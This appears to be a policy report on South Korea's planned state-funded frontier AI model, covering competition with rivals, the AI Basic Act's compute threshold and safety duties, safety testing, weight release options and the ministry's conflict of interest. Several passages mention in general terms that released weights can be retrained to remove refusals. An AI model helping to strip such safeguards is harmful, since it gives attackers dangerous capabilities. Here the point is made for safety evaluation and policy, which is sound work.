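The leading AI companies have begun to use their models to build the next ones, which could make them harder to catch up with. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

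It is less clear how much faster this makes the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because the company also had far more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a simple formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

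software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. A Korean team with equally good researchers but a tenth of a rival's research computing would progress about 35 per cent as fast under this formula. If AI also doubled the rival's labour but not the Korean team's, the figure would drop to 24 per cent.

The formula describes finding improvements, which is slower than copying published ones, so it underestimates how fast a team can progress by only copying. A Korean team can also pay for good AI assistants. But leading companies may withhold their best models for months, and their restrictions on building competitors could cover some of the code an assistant writes. If AI does most of the leaders' research by 2028, even a steady follower could fall further behind.

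### The Emirates and Japan

The experience of the United Arab Emirates is a useful warning because the country had plenty of money. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch. Training took about 7 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Falcon topped the main ranking of open models and performed somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

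The institute lost that position. In February 2024 the Emirates promised $300 million for the open development of Falcon. The institute kept releasing models, but its next ones were much smaller. By August 2026 no Emirati model scored as high as Upstage's Solar Pro 4 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Falcon 180B shows that a state can produce a model near the top of the open model rankings with one well-funded training run, but it was soon overtaken. The Korean project is far larger, but it could also fall behind if the government stops after the first model.

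Japan has planned a longer effort. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government intended to give about 1 trillion yen (roughly $6.5 billion) over five years to a new company to develop domestic AI models, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks among the expected participants. That is nearly twice the Korean state's contribution, although the yearly average of $1.3 billion is well below what Korea plans to spend in 2027.

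Noetra's planned site would also hold nearly three times as many GPUs as Korea's. But no Japanese model had overtaken Solar Pro 4 by August 2026, so Japan has yet to show what this level of funding can produce. Japan's five-year commitment is still worth copying, because researchers and private investors are more likely to join a project they expect to continue after its first model.

### Good enough for Korean users

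As Minister Bae argues, most industrial users do not need the largest model. The contest has already produced models they can use, at a small fraction of the frontier project's cost, and a better model would do more kinds of work for them.

The general public will be harder to win over, because most Koreans who use AI apps already use ChatGPT. A Korean model that matched Chinese models would still need a better service, a lower price or some local feature that ChatGPT lacks. The public AI service may attract users because it is free, but the ministry will learn little from it about whether people would choose a Korean model if they had to pay.

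The shortage is in the work of turning a model into something useful. Chae Hyo-geun, vice chairman of the Korea IT service industry association, told 김 that the final budget offered software companies little noticeable improvement. Chae wants investment to go to companies that can design AI systems and services properly. Since most small firms can't afford to build and run their own systems, Chae also proposed helping them use existing AI services and linking that support to the government's smart-factory programmes.

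If wide use in Korea were the only aim, the government could spend much less than 4.7 trillion won and put part of the savings into such help. The full sum makes sense only if the state also wants a model near the Chinese level and the ability to train its successor. Those aims require the large cluster and a budget after 2027.

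## Safety duties and release of the finished model

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, took effect on 22 January 2026. It would apply to the lead developer as it does to any company that builds AI, but its duties for the most powerful systems apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The project's model would probably exceed that threshold, though the developer could meet the ministry's performance target without doing so.

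### The compute threshold

Article 32 of the Act sets safety duties for what lawyers call high-performance AI. The compute threshold is in Article 24 of the enforcement decree, the government's detailed rules under the Act. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim gives it in English as "cumulative computational resources of 10²⁶ floating-point operations or more in training". The system must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have broad and significant effects on fundamental rights. The duties apply only if a model meets all these conditions, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

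Some English accounts, including ZwillGen's, mistakenly give the threshold as operations "per second". The threshold is a total number of operations, and a speed that high would be more than 500,000 times the combined peak of the project's 10,000 chips. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the final decree left out the safety provisions. This is probably also wrong, since Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, both describe the threshold as part of the current rules.

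A 100-day run on the whole cluster would exceed the threshold even at the low estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 20 per cent of their 8-bit peak, the chips would reach the threshold in about 33 days. A run on a small part of the cluster could stay below the threshold, but the total is cumulative, so training after the main run may also count. The ministry's draft guidelines of September 2025 cover which parts of the work to include in the total and when to add them up, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025).

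No Korean model has come close to the Article 32 compute threshold. The main training of SK Telecom's A.X K2 used about a sixtieth of that amount, and the leading Chinese open models of mid-2026 probably stayed below it too, so a Korean developer could match those models without falling under the Article 32 duties. The developer could also argue that a model meant to rank just behind China's best does not use cutting-edge technology, although the ministry would find it hard to agree after spending 4.7 trillion won on it.

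In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Kyoungsic Min criticised the ministry for narrowing the law to as few companies as possible. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. By rough estimates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would just exceed the EU threshold.

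### What the developer would owe

Above the threshold, the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life. According to an analysis from the Taiwanese university NYCU, the developer must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results of this work to the science minister, but does not need the minister's approval before releasing the model.

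The 2025 draft of the ministry's detailed notice defined risk as a technically foreseeable possibility that using a system will violate fundamental rights or endanger public safety. The foreseeability requirement protects companies from blame for accidents they could not have predicted. But it is poorly suited to frontier models, because developers often discover what such a model can do only after training it.

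The notice is meant to set out what companies have to document, when to file it and how to handle incidents, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. It was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. That day the software industry group BSA (2026) asked the ministry to postpone the notice until work on revising the Act was finished. If the ministry agrees, the developer could start in March 2027 knowing its general duties but not the procedure for meeting them.

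The minister can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. That is less than a tenth of the budgeted price of one of the project's GPUs. An order to stop offering the model would harm the company far more than the fine, but the ministry may be unwilling to issue one.

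The ministry is also holding off on most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations. This grace period will end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, about five weeks before March. The finished model will come out after the grace period ends, unless the ministry extends it by a year or so.

Some duties apply whatever the model's size. Companies must tell users that a service runs on generative AI and label its output. If a product uses the model in medical care, hiring or loan decisions, the Act may class it as high-impact AI, which requires human supervision, a plan for explaining results and records kept for five years. The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security, so a military version might be exempt, but a model also sold to companies would not be.

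### Changes under discussion

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and all were at an early stage when *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) described them. The bill that matters most for this project, from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage individual models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies fix an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

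Kim Seong-won's bill would address a weakness that Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, described at a seminar on 1 October. Choi reportedly said that the existing categories, including the one based on compute, cannot adequately manage the risks of frontier AI because its abilities are general and hard to predict. Efficiency gains support this view, since newer models such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash seem to need much less compute for the same performance. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models each year.

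Businesses want lighter regulation. In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Basic Act, 박 reported, and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers. On 6 November the government adopted a framework for AI legislation to prevent overlapping laws. It will rely on the Basic Act and other existing laws where it can and legislate separately for gaps such as defence and security, according to Seoul Shinmun. Officials call the project a national security asset, so it could fall under both the existing laws and the separate legislation.

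### Who would test the model

Neither the ministry nor Korea's AI Safety Institute seems to have published anything about safety tests for the frontier project or the institute's role in them.

Article 12 of the Act provides the legal basis for the institute, which is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. Its staff translated and explained the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (최, 송 and colleagues, in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*), so they have at least studied stricter requirements than Korea's.

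The national foundation model contest provides little precedent for safety duties. In August, safety was one of seven subjects in a benchmark on which the best team scored only slightly above the average, so safety is very unlikely to have affected the result.

A useful test for a frontier model would be much more specific. For cybersecurity, testers would give the model ordinary hacking tools and see whether it can break into realistic systems without help. For biology, they would measure how much it helps people without specialist training plan dangerous work. They should also test a version with its refusals removed, because an attacker would make one from published weights.

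Officials want the model to be safe but don't want to delay its development. Minister Bae wrote on 16 September that Korea should accelerate research boldly but needs brakes that work. He added that slowing down is a very different matter for a country that is still catching up, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. At the October seminar, Upstage head Kim Sung-hoon went further, saying Korea should first obtain AI that can improve itself and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with other countries. Upstage is a possible bidder, so the ministry cannot assume that the winner will put safety first unless the contract requires it.

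### Publishing the weights or keeping them

The ministry does not seem to have said whether the developer must, or even may, publish the model's weights. The contest offers a precedent for publishing them. In 2025 the judges gave teams credit for promising to let other companies use their models commercially, and Ha Jung-woo's world ranking for Korea counts the resulting models as open-weight. But the state supported those teams with grants, and their models were too weak to add much to what attackers could already download.

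Publishing the model's weights would most help Korean companies that cannot send their data to an outside supplier. A battery maker could run the model on its own machines and adapt it with production records that never leave the factory. Universities could study the weights directly, and copies would remain available if the developer failed or a foreign company bought it.

Investors would lose exclusivity, though that may matter less than they fear. 박 describes the goal as surpassing the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba, while Vice Minister Ryu spoke of coming close to them. If the model only comes close, investors with exclusive rights would be trying to sell access to it while better models were free to download. Exclusivity would be worth much more if the model were clearly ahead.

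Cybersecurity is the strongest reason to keep the weights closed. A company that hosts its model can watch for attacks, close accounts and repair safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once the weights are public, anyone, including North Korean hackers, can download the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost, and nobody can recall the copies.

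This conflicts with one of Bae's reasons for the project, which is the need to counter cyber threats. A model good enough at finding security weaknesses to help with defense would also be useful for exploiting them. The developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than a trained refusal, but leaving out hacking would damage the model's ordinary programming skills.

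A Korean model adds little danger if an equally capable Chinese one is already public. The ministry could therefore test both models on hacking and biology just before release and allow publication only if the Korean model gave attackers no significant new ability. The tests should include Korean-language fraud and attacks on Korean industrial systems, where local training data might make the model unusually effective.

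| Form of release | Who could use the model | Control over misuse | What investors would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | Anyone | Almost none | A short head start |
| Publish after 6 to 12 months | Customers first, then anyone | Only until publication | Exclusive sales while the model is new |
| Publish a smaller version only | Anyone for the small model, customers for the large one | Good for the large model | Exclusive use of the large model |
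| Give access to vetted organisations only | Approved companies and public bodies | Strongest | Exclusivity, but few customers |

Delaying publication looks like the best default. Models age so quickly that investors would earn most of their income from exclusivity in the first year, and by then other developers may have published an equally strong model. If the model failed the comparison, the developer could publish a smaller version and keep the large one for vetted users.

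If the weights are closed, the state would also need a safeguard. If only the developer held them, Korea would depend on a domestic company instead of a foreign one, and the state might own less than a third of that company's shares. The ministry could require a secure copy of the weights that a public body may run if the developer closes or changes owners.

### Sponsor and regulator

The science ministry plans to choose the developer and invest public money in it. Under the Act, the science minister would also receive that developer's risk reports, investigate violations and decide whether to order it to stop. The minister is also responsible for operating the AI Safety Institute, according to DLA Piper.

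Before the project began, the Ministry of Science and ICT already administered the Act, which has one chapter on fostering the AI industry and another on making AI trustworthy. The project adds a large financial stake for the state. An order to withdraw the model could wipe out much of the value of the state's shares and would embarrass the minister, who proposed the project. The ministry is still writing the detailed safety rules while it prepares to pick the company that may be the first in Korea to fall under them.

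No safeguard separating the two roles seems to have been announced. 

The Korea Development Bank's review, which 안 reports, is financial. Other agencies handle personal data, communications and competition, but none is responsible for judging whether a frontier model is safe. The National AI Strategy Committee could in principle take a wider view, but the president chairs it, and Ha, its full-time vice chair, told the October seminar that Korea had no choice but to acquire safe frontier AI.

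At the same seminar, Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, called for the capacity to evaluate and control models' risks independently within Korea. An independent evaluator would also be the most direct remedy for the ministry's double role, though Lee was not speaking about that. Article 39 of the Act covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks to others, so the minister may be able to hand over the review of this developer's reports without a new law.

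Korea has separated the roles of promoter and regulator before. Until 2011, the ministry that promoted nuclear research also regulated nuclear safety. After the Fukushima accident, the government moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Safety and Security Commission.

As sponsor, the ministry can write much stronger safety terms into the investment contract than the Act contains, and enforce them by withholding chips instead of imposing a 30 million won fine. It could make each new batch of GPUs conditional on passing outside tests, and give the evaluator the power to delay publication. Such terms would be easiest to set in the tender notice, before the ministry has a chosen developer to protect.
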